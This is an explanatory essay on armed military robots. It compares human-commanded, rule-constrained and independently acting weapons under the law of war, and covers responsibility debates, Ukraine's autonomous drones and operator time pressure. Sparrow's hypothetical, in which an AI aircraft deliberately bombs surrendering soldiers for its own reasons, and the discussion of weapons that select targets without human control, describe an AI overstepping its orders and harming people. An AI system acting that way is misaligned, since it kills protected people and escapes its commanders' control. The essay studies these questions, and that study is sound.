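# Human-commanded and rule-bound military robots: the case for them and the difficulty of writing the rules

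## What is the difference between a robot that obeys, one that follows rules and one that decides for itself?

Armed forces use robots to scout, carry supplies, clear bombs and, increasingly, attack. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts without depending entirely on human control. By this definition a child's remote-controlled car is not a robot, but the Predator drone is, because it handles part of its own navigation even though a pilot flies it from far away.

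An army that arms a robot must decide who or what chooses its targets. Some people argue that the robot should always obey a human commander. Others would let it act alone, but only within strict rules of engagement (a military's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may fire) that programmers have written into its software. Both groups want to avoid a robot that decides for itself whom to attack. Much of the dispute is about a weakness the two proposals share, which is that the people who give orders or write rules cannot foresee everything that happens in combat.

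### Three designs for an armed robot

A human-commanded weapon attacks only what a person has ordered or approved, but much of the process can still be automated. Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy directive on the subject, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as an operator has selected that target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing the target and much less on how sophisticated the machine is.

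An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, define it in nearly the same words. Diplomats have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The weapon's sensors measure heat, movement, shape or a radar echo, software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the shot. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts even landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines.

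A rule-constrained autonomous weapon may attack only when rules written into its software allow it. Schneier's 2009 blog post *History and Ethics of Military Robots* quotes a simple example from P. W. Singer, who wrote a well-known book on robots in war. Singer's robot fires without asking anyone if the object ahead is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, the tank is in an authorised free-fire zone, and no friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. Its programmers might also make it call for a human decision whenever it detects civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is similar. It is a software component that checks each proposed attack against encoded rules and blocks any that break them.

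An independently acting weapon has no fixed list of permissions and decides by its own learned or reasoned judgement. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) observe in *Robots in War* that learning may help a robot respond to new situations, since nobody can predict them all. But they add that designers cannot say with reasonable certainty what such a robot will learn, because if they could, they would program it in.

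### An armed man enters a house

Suppose a robot with a machine gun patrols a street at dusk in a contested town. Its camera picks up a man with a rifle walking into a two-storey house. Washing hangs from a window, so a family may live there. Nobody has fired.

The human-commanded robot keeps its gun still and sends the pictures to its operator. The operator may recognise the man as a local policeman, may ask a drone crew to look at the back of the house, or may have to call a superior for approval to shoot into a house. If the robot fires, the operator and whoever authorised the shot made the decision. If nobody answers the call, the robot does nothing, which is good if the man is a policeman and bad if he is setting up an ambush.

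The rule-constrained robot goes through its list and has trouble with the first item, identifying the target. A camera can plausibly identify a T-80, but seeing a rifle is not enough to identify an enemy fighter, because the man holding it may be a guard or a shopkeeper afraid of looters. Suppose the rules allow fire only at people who are in enemy uniform or already shooting, and never into a dwelling unless the sensors show it to be empty. The software finds no uniform, no shooting and an unknown number of civilians, so the robot does not fire. If the rules instead made anyone carrying a rifle in this zone after curfew a target, and counted civilians only when a sensor detected them, the same robot would fire on the same evidence. The decision belongs to the people who wrote the rules, perhaps weeks earlier, and to the commander who switched the robot on in a street full of houses. The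 software sorts sensor readings into "rifle", "uniform" and "civilian", and it can sort them wrongly.

No one has decided beforehand what the independently acting robot should do in this case. A trained model weighs how the man holds the rifle, the hour, the washing and the general aim of the patrol. The robot may then shoot, wait outside the door or drive on, and it might act differently on a slightly different evening. People did choose the training data, accept the test results and send the robot out, but whether that is enough to make any of them answerable is disputed. The claim that no one can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does is called the responsibility gap.

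### In the loop, on the loop

Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service describes the human as "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

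If the operator does nothing, because the link has dropped or another screen has distracted them, a weapon with a person in the loop doesn't fire, but one with a person on the loop does. The second kind is therefore still autonomous, and the Pentagon classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon if the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. How useful this veto is depends on how many seconds the operator has.

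The phrase "human in the loop" also describes American policy less well than many people suppose. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase never appears in the policy. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person may exercise well before the shot. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons do currently have someone "on the loop", supervising them in real time, and that armies generally point them at missiles, radars and warships. These are all much easier targets than the man in the doorway.

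### Autonomous does not mean independent

A soldier alone on night patrol chooses his own path and, within his orders, when to fire, so he acts autonomously while remaining under command. Szelowski, a retired lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps Reserve, bases his defence of armed robots in *Mad, Mad Killer Robots* on this distinction between autonomy and independence. He argues that no link in a military chain of command is truly independent, including a robot in a unit. His best example is the anti-missile battery. When commanders fear an attack by high-speed missiles, they can set the battery to automatic, and it then fires at anything that fits a given profile. The commander who switched it to automatic is responsible for the result.

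Szelowski goes further and holds that robots by their nature cannot go rogue, which is much harder to accept because it assumes that a machine under orders does what the order-giver meant. Lin and colleagues consider it outdated to believe that robots do only what people have programmed them to do, because teams write programs with millions of lines, no single member knows the whole program, and parts of it may interact in ways that nobody tested. Putting a robot in the chain of command settles who is in charge of it, but how it will behave is a separate question for engineering and testing.

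The word "independently" in "independently acting weapon" refers to where the judgement comes from, because even such a weapon goes where a commander sends it.

### The legal minimum

All three designs must comply with the same law, much of which is set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC considers the core rules to be customary law as well, binding even states that have not joined the treaty.

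Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. An object is military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank generally qualifies by its nature, while a house qualifies only in some circumstances, such as when fighters are using it. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He loses his protection during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain, and a camera would record the same theft either way. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that they are.

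Fighters may not be attacked once they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. This can happen within seconds, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to make this comparison beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. Firing into the house might be proportionate if the man is directing an assault and the family has fled, but it would be very hard to defend if he is a lone sentry and the family is inside.

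Attackers must also take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For the robot in the street, a feasible precaution might be to wait ten minutes for the man to come out.

These duties fall on people, and autonomy changes when people have to carry them out. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC concludes that commanders must judge, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might make across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC doubts that anyone can do this for human targets and recommends a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Such a ban would prohibit using either the robot that follows rules or the one that decides for itself on this street.

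### What rules of engagement add

Rules of engagement add to the law. They may be stricter than the law but not looser, and commanders change them from one operation to the next. Most sets define who is hostile. A command may declare an entire enemy force hostile, so that troops may attack its members wherever they identify them, or it may tell troops to respond only to conduct. The conduct is usually either a hostile act, meaning an attack already under way, or hostile intent, meaning signs that someone is about to attack. Most sets also require positive identification, which means the shooter must be reasonably certain before firing that the target is legitimate. The rules also list places that troops must leave alone, such as hospitals and religious or cultural sites, and set out who may authorise what. For example, a sergeant may approve a rifle shot, while an air strike on a house needs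 approval from a headquarters.

The man with the rifle has committed no hostile act. Whether he has shown hostile intent depends on things the camera may have missed, such as whether he looked back at the patrol before he went in. Under rules based on conduct, most soldiers would probably hold fire and watch the door. If the command has declared an enemy militia hostile, the decision depends on whether he belongs to it.

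### Where one design turns into another

The three designs overlap more than their definitions suggest. A rule is an order given in advance. "Fire on any T-80 in this zone" binds a robot much as it would bind a gunner, and whoever wrote it has in a general way ordered each shot that follows. A commander who launches an independently acting weapon has also given an order, though a vague one. The ICRC makes this point against those who speak of the weapon's "decision", insisting that a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack.

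An order given in advance, though, rests on less knowledge than one given on the spot. "Shoot that man now" is based on what the commander can see, while "Shoot armed men in this district until Friday" is based on a guess about who will be carrying a rifle there until then. In the ICRC's (2026) account of autonomous weapons, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* draws the strict conclusion that earlier human input cannot substitute for control at the time of use. That is persuasive for a long patrol through a town, but less so for a battery firing automatically at incoming missiles, because the commander has little left to guess. The limits that the ICRC recommends on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes all reduce how much the commander has to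 guess.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, the difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon can be small. A missile is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and the missile picks one of them, but autonomous if the operator selects only a model of tank. Software chooses the individual tank in both cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

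Rule-constrained and independently acting weapons also overlap in how they perceive their surroundings. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian works only if the robot can tell civilians from fighters, and it would probably use a trained model to do so. Singer conceded that his own checklist depends on a judgement call about whether someone is an enemy, which gets harder when the enemy hides among civilians. A robot could therefore obey all its rules and still kill someone based on a model's guess. Szelowski would keep the rules of engagement out of the software. He thinks a commander applies them by choosing where, when and with what weapon to send the robot, and that programming the law of war into it would be dangerous because it would shift responsibility from commanders to machines.

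### When the question became practical

Landmines and automatic missile defences are old, but armed robots that might encounter people at close range became a practical prospect in the 2000s, when Congress wanted one-third of US deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The conduct of human soldiers was an argument for using such robots. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily, and nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. In their 2008 study for the Navy, they therefore proposed that a robot need only behave more lawfully than human troops. Programming it to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement seemed enough for that, though they added that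 this might be harder than it sounds. Most robots at the time were semi-autonomous at best.

By March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya had described weapons programmed to attack with no data link to an operator, in a passage that the campaign group Article 36 quotes in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. Five years later such weapons appear in procurement schedules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and that the next day the Army told its units to speed up the fielding of autonomous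 combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028. An internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the new command, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

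## Why should a battlefield robot stay under human orders?

People who want armed robots to stay under human orders usually make one of four arguments, which concern who is responsible for a death, who can make sense of a confused fight, how an army keeps control of its own weapons, and what it owes the people it kills. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the four do not all require the same amount of human control.

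### Who answers for the dead

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners are costly to guard or that the sight would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should a court try here? His argument runs:

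1. A war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When a weapon with this much autonomy kills unlawfully, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly on grounds of respect. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for it, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds a practical reason: nobody can prosecute war crimes if there is never a culprit. He allows for freak accidents and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks anti-personnel mines are such a weapon, because nobody takes responsibility for choosing their victims.

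To support the second premise, he considers who might be to blame. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer has accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

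Armies usually prefer to blame the commanding officer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts this reasoning for any weapon that is merely inaccurate. But he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

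The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine. An army could destroy it or lock it up, but Sparrow holds that punishment requires suffering, of a kind that would make us feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person. Sending it to be destroyed would be as grave as sending a soldier to die, so the army would have lost its reason for building robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines this objection at length and credits Sparrow with its fullest development.

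Sparrow compares the robots he has in mind to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own choices that the adults who order them into battle do not control them, but the children do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

He grants that the problem goes away for a while if a human operator has to approve every use of lethal force. He doubts that armies will keep to this, since combat is speeding up and robots that need no approval would have an advantage. Approval may also hide the problem. If a fighter pilot shoots down an aircraft that software wrongly marked as hostile, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame.

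Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, replied to Sparrow with his colleagues Wagner and Duncan in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. They agree that someone must be responsible but deny that this is hard to arrange. They would require people to accept responsibility before the mission. An operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a superior has already cleared. The program shows in plain language each rule that would oblige the robot to fire, along with relevant past cases, and the operator has to accept the rules one at a time. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The people who wrote the rules of engagement and those who translated them into code are each responsible for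 their own part.

Under this scheme, anyone who knowingly authorises the weapon or changes its behaviour during the mission is responsible for what it does. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, but making it fire against its rules takes two people with separate codes, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype on two scenarios taken from real events, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the program correctly showed the user that the robot had to fire on such targets but not near cultural property. This showed that the program displayed the right warnings, but later experiments would have to test whether operators who see them obey the law more often.

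A typed name proves that an officer knew the rules, but Sparrow's complaint was about control. Arkin and colleagues leave learning robots out of their argument, and they cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, on why an operator cannot predict what such a machine will do. Sparrow exempted existing "fire and forget" weapons from his complaint. Arkin's reply therefore works well for a rule-constrained weapon but barely applies to one that acts independently. Even with a rule-constrained weapon, Arkin's team excludes opaque machine learning only from the components that apply the rules, so the officer who ticked the box still cannot inspect a trained model that sorts civilians from fighters.

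*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that the argument rests on an incoherent presupposition. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also disputes it, treating artificial intelligence as the latest step in a long trend, running through artillery and strategic bombing, that has moved those who use force further from those who suffer it. It holds that the moral structure stays the same as the distance grows. That may be right about blame, but establishing guilt in court is harder. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the group, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said it would be difficult to convict an operator for the unpredictable acts of a machine whose workings the operator cannot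 understand.

### A platoon leader's wrong call

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers on a high ridge in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. They had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

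Ramos concludes that machines should inform decisions in close ground combat but never make them. He argues that such combat depends on reading intentions, which software cannot do. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or getting ready to shoot. Software compares pixels with statistical patterns it has learned and produces probabilities, which he does not regard as understanding. He rejects the view, which he associates with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that more data and computing power will overcome this limitation.

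He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, because there is little clutter there and sensors can tell objects apart fairly easily. The case against these weapons therefore depends partly on where they fight. He also concedes that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome on the ridge.

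A critic could use that second concession to argue the opposite. Ramos had air support, radios, elite troops and decades of doctrine behind him, and human judgement still failed. By his account, the people on the ridge were wrong about who was where, and nobody misread a child or a man at a window. Computers may be better at tracking positions than tired people in smoke. A weapon loaded with the positions of friendly troops and a fixed rule against firing near them might not have fired. But a machine that relied on the same intercepts and reports of movement might have fired too, and sooner. Judging which is more likely would take evidence from many engagements.

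The story is better evidence for a division of labour, and Arkin's design includes a version of this. Even when a human has taken direct control of the robot, the system warns of any rule the shot would break, and the operator must confirm before firing. A warning like that would have left the decision with Ramos, and everybody would still have known at once who had given the order, as they clearly did in his account.

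Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, take a more radical position than Ramos. They oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Their case does not depend on machines making mistakes, so it would still hold after technical progress that might undermine his.

### An army has to be able to direct its weapons

The argument from the chain of command is that a force is controllable only if every part of it obeys orders, so armed robots must obey them too. Generals cannot keep a ceasefire, for example, if some of their units may ignore it. Szelowski, a retired Marine officer, links this argument to command responsibility, which he says makes commanders answerable for what they do, what they fail to do and what their subordinates do. He traces the principle to the Hague Convention of 1907.

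Szelowski agrees with Ramos that people judge and machines only compute, but he argues that the commander does the judging before the robot sets out. He compares the robot to a police dog. The dog cannot evaluate the law when it attacks a suspect, and the officer who released it is responsible.

Putting a robot in the chain of command does not make it predictable, though, since Sparrow's child soldiers have commanders too. The dog seems a reassuring comparison because a trained dog does only a few things, which its handler has seen many times. A robot that follows a short list of tested rules is like the dog. A weapon that acts independently is closer to the child soldier, because it can do far more things that nobody has seen it do.

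An intact chain of command does not prevent mistakes either, as one of Szelowski's own examples shows. In April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, even though orders and permissions had gone through the proper channels. A pilot had mistaken the helicopters by sight for Iraqi Hinds, and a controller aboard a radar aircraft had authorised the shot. A perfectly obedient robot would also carry out unlawful orders.

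The chain of command does offer a way to divide blame. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by looking at the whole military hierarchy instead of seeking one person to blame. The general who approved the weapon, the officer who chose the area and the operator who launched it each made decisions that contributed to the death. Armies already treat many failures this way. But each share of blame may become too small to justify punishing anyone, and the approach works only if an army records who decided what, which Arkin's checkboxes and typed names would help it do.

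### Whether a person must decide a person's death

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked what role people would want in war if they had all the technology in the world (CNAS 2018). Those who appeal to human dignity reply that a person should still decide whether another person dies, even if machines made no mistakes and someone was always accountable for them. In their view, whoever decides to kill must be able to grasp what a life is worth, and a machine cannot.

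The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued since 2012 that there is a duty not to give machines the authority to start lethal force, so a human must judge its legitimacy in every case. Human Rights Watch objects to such delegation because machines are not alive and so cannot understand or respect the value of life, and because their algorithms reduce people to data points. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes a joint appeal from August 2026 in which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans.

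The obvious objection is that killing someone with a shell shows them no respect either. The gunner may be many miles away and may never learn whom he killed. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, gives a more modern example in Jordan Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot launches a missile at what he believes is an enemy radar, and no human controls it after launch. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. The radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Armies have used such missiles since the 1980s.

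Sparrow also defends the dignity argument in *Robots and respect* (2016), which holds that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy fighters. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory" and concludes that it cannot support a moral difference. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller instead objects, much as the ICRC does, to saying that a weapon "decides" to kill. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that the word hardly matters, because the weapon still changes what the humans around it decide.

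That answer points to a difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon that hunts people. The gunner, or whoever gave him the coordinates, chose a place and time because of what he thought was there. The autonomous weapon kills a person because he matched a profile, and nobody may ever have considered him or the place where he was standing. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds a concern about scale, drawing on the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that handing killing over to systems would make it more dispassionate and more common.

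This saves the part of the argument that explains why many people who tolerate artillery want to ban anti-personnel mines. But that part should also apply to modern anti-tank mines, which pick their victims by profile too, because there are people inside the tank. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says he finds it hard to get very worried about such mines. If he is right, either a tank crew's dignity counts for less or something besides dignity explains the difference between the two kinds of mine, such as the near certainty that anyone in an enemy tank is a fighter.

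### Every shot, a type of target, or only a power to stop

Approving a type of target can satisfy the responsibility argument, provided that the person who approves it can roughly foresee what the weapon will hit. Sparrow reasons this way about a drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. The *New York Times* had reported that it was fully autonomous, but he was not convinced, because Russians had chosen gas tanks as the type of target and had picked the service station to fire it towards. Someone can be held responsible for those choices. It is harder to blame a person who only watches a screen and can stop an attack, especially if he had only seconds to act.

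Under Ramos's argument, a human must approve every shot in streets and mountains, while at sea or high in the air it might be enough to approve a type of target. The approval also has to involve some thought. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that faster targeting can reduce human judgement to procedure. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes how an operator who trusts software too much could approve a faulty recommendation in seconds. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, would therefore look for human judgement across the whole engagement, not only in what an operator can do after activation. An officer who spends an hour choosing the target type, area and time limit may exercise more judgement than one who clicks "approve" forty times in that hour.

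Szelowski requires the least, only that a commander set the criteria before launch. He does not insist on a stop button, but his own premise seems to imply the need for one, at least for weapons that stay out for hours, because a general who cannot recall a robot after a ceasefire no longer controls that part of his force.

The dignity argument is the most demanding, but it covers the fewest weapons. Human Rights Watch would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that attack objects, within limits on targets, area and time, if operators understand them and can intervene. Asaro's duty requires a human judgement in each case, so approving "armed men in this district" as a target would not be enough, because the approver has not considered any particular man.

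## Can human command hold when links fail, seconds count or the order is unlawful?

The case for human command depends on orders that reach the robot in time, are lawful and carefully considered, and are carried out as the person meant. Any of these conditions can fail in combat. In Ukraine, jammers cut the link between pilots and their drones every day.

### When jamming cuts the link

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong radio signals on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to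 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so the pilot loses control during the final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Front-line operators told Bondar that cheap FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots manage only 30 to 50%.

A drone that only ever followed orders would have none to follow once its link failed. It could crash, hover until its battery ran out, or go home if it could find the way. Ukraine and Russia now have drones that finish the attack instead. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that these drones lock on to the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact, and that Ukraine had installed some of the systems in thousands of drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russian developers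 of the Tyuvik drone say it can strike a target without further contact once an operator has selected it.

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. On the way to the target area, the pilot watches a reading of signal strength against noise. If jamming pushes it towards zero, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and the drone steers itself into the chosen point. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge its path, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank.

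The claims about how often this works come from people who build, buy or fly the drones. Bondar's interviewees, from several military organisations and companies, agreed that it raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and the report says that attackers then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Fourth Law, which makes a rival module, told Litnarovych, a writer for UNITED24 Media, that its product makes strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine quotes a pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade as saying that only about half of the brigade's first 20 strikes with the same module succeeded, although all ten of the first test launches had hit. Twenty strikes are so few that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70%. The drone usually reaches the tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it, so a strike counted as a success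 may not have destroyed its target.

The technology has still spread quickly. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 had AI features. In September 2026 a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, short-range quadcopters got such guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range drones followed in 2026.

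When a pilot locks a drone on to a truck, a human has still chosen the target. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that locks on from a kilometre away hits the truck 50 seconds later, and morally this differs little from firing a guided missile. But if the link has gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a bus pulls alongside during those 50 seconds or the crew climb out with their hands up, as the law of war would otherwise require. The time between lock-on and impact is getting longer. The Ukrainian company ZIR told CSIS that its module can operate alone for up to three kilometres, which takes two and a half minutes at the same speed.

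The software may also begin to do some of the target selection. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that when he sets his marker two or three kilometres out, the software adjusts it to the car. This is convenient if there is only one car on the road, but if there are two and one belongs to a family, the adjustment could determine which car is hit and who is killed.

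The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026) says that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. The ministry's account of its longer-range drones, relayed in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), seems to conflict with this. In that account, operators fly the drone to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The software looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on whatever it recognises as a valid target and guides the drone into a dive. Both accounts could be true if an operator confirms the marker over a working link, or if the ministry counts choosing the grid as the final decision. In the second case, the software picks the vehicle, and the Pentagon and the ICRC would call the drone an autonomous weapon.

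How much this matters depends on what is in the grid. An engineer told RBC-Ukraine that software struggles greatly to recognise soldiers on foot reliably without advanced optics, and a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade complained to Euromaidan Press that the targeting system his unit tested handled moving targets badly. Russian troops have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the software. A supply road far behind the front, with little traffic except army lorries, suits such drones much better than a town.

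Some pilots keep control until impact by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian crew commander told a reporter for the Pulitzer Center that electronic warfare does not work on these drones. But the cable limits them to short range, so the pilot has to work fairly close to the front, at some risk. The commander said that enemy drones had made getting a pilot into position a whole special operation.

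### Fifteen seconds

Even a perfect link doesn't help if the person at the other end has no time to answer. If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 10 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres a second (about twice the speed of sound), the missile will arrive in just under 15 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. If the ship has to destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away to escape the debris, the crew has about 12 seconds to do so. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes two seconds to get there, and the radar may need three to establish that the object is real and heading for the ship. This leaves the operator about seven seconds to notice the alarm, consider whether the object might be an airliner and press a button. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than two seconds for each.

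For this reason, commanders who expect fast missiles put their batteries on automatic, as in Szelowski's example. Human judgement then has to come earlier, when the commander decides whether the airspace is empty enough to allow it. Automatic mode suits a ship far from any air route, but not a battery beside a civilian airport.

Most ground robots don't have to fire within seconds. The international lawyers Grimal and Pollard point out in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that an unmanned system could, and perhaps should, hesitate before using force because no human life is directly at risk on its side. A soldier may die while waiting to see whether a man is raising a rifle or a broom, but a robot may only need repairs. The exception is a robot that is protecting soldiers, since its delay puts them in danger.

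An operator who commands many robots can also run short of time, even when no single decision is urgent. Suppose one operator commands 20 robots, and each sends a request to fire once every ten minutes. The operator needs 45 seconds to study the pictures, check the map and decide, so every ten minutes of fighting produces 15 minutes of work. The operator could just about keep up with 13 robots if the requests came at even intervals, but robots in the same area tend to meet the same enemy at the same time. If ten of them send requests at once, the tenth waits almost seven minutes before the operator looks at its request, and by then the picture is out of date.

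An army could train more operators, but this would defeat much of the purpose in Ukraine, whose army wants robots because it is short of soldiers. An army could also let the robots wait for an operator and lose some fights. It could have the operator approve a type of target in an area instead of each shot, which gives up command over individual attacks. Or operators could spend less time on each request, which armies have a strong incentive to allow. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the advantage in modern war goes to the side that can detect, decide and strike faster than its enemy can respond.

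### Approval without judgement

An operator who has three seconds to look at a picture will probably rely on whatever the software recommends. Excessive trust in a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias, can lead people to act on bad advice and to overlook things the machine has not flagged.

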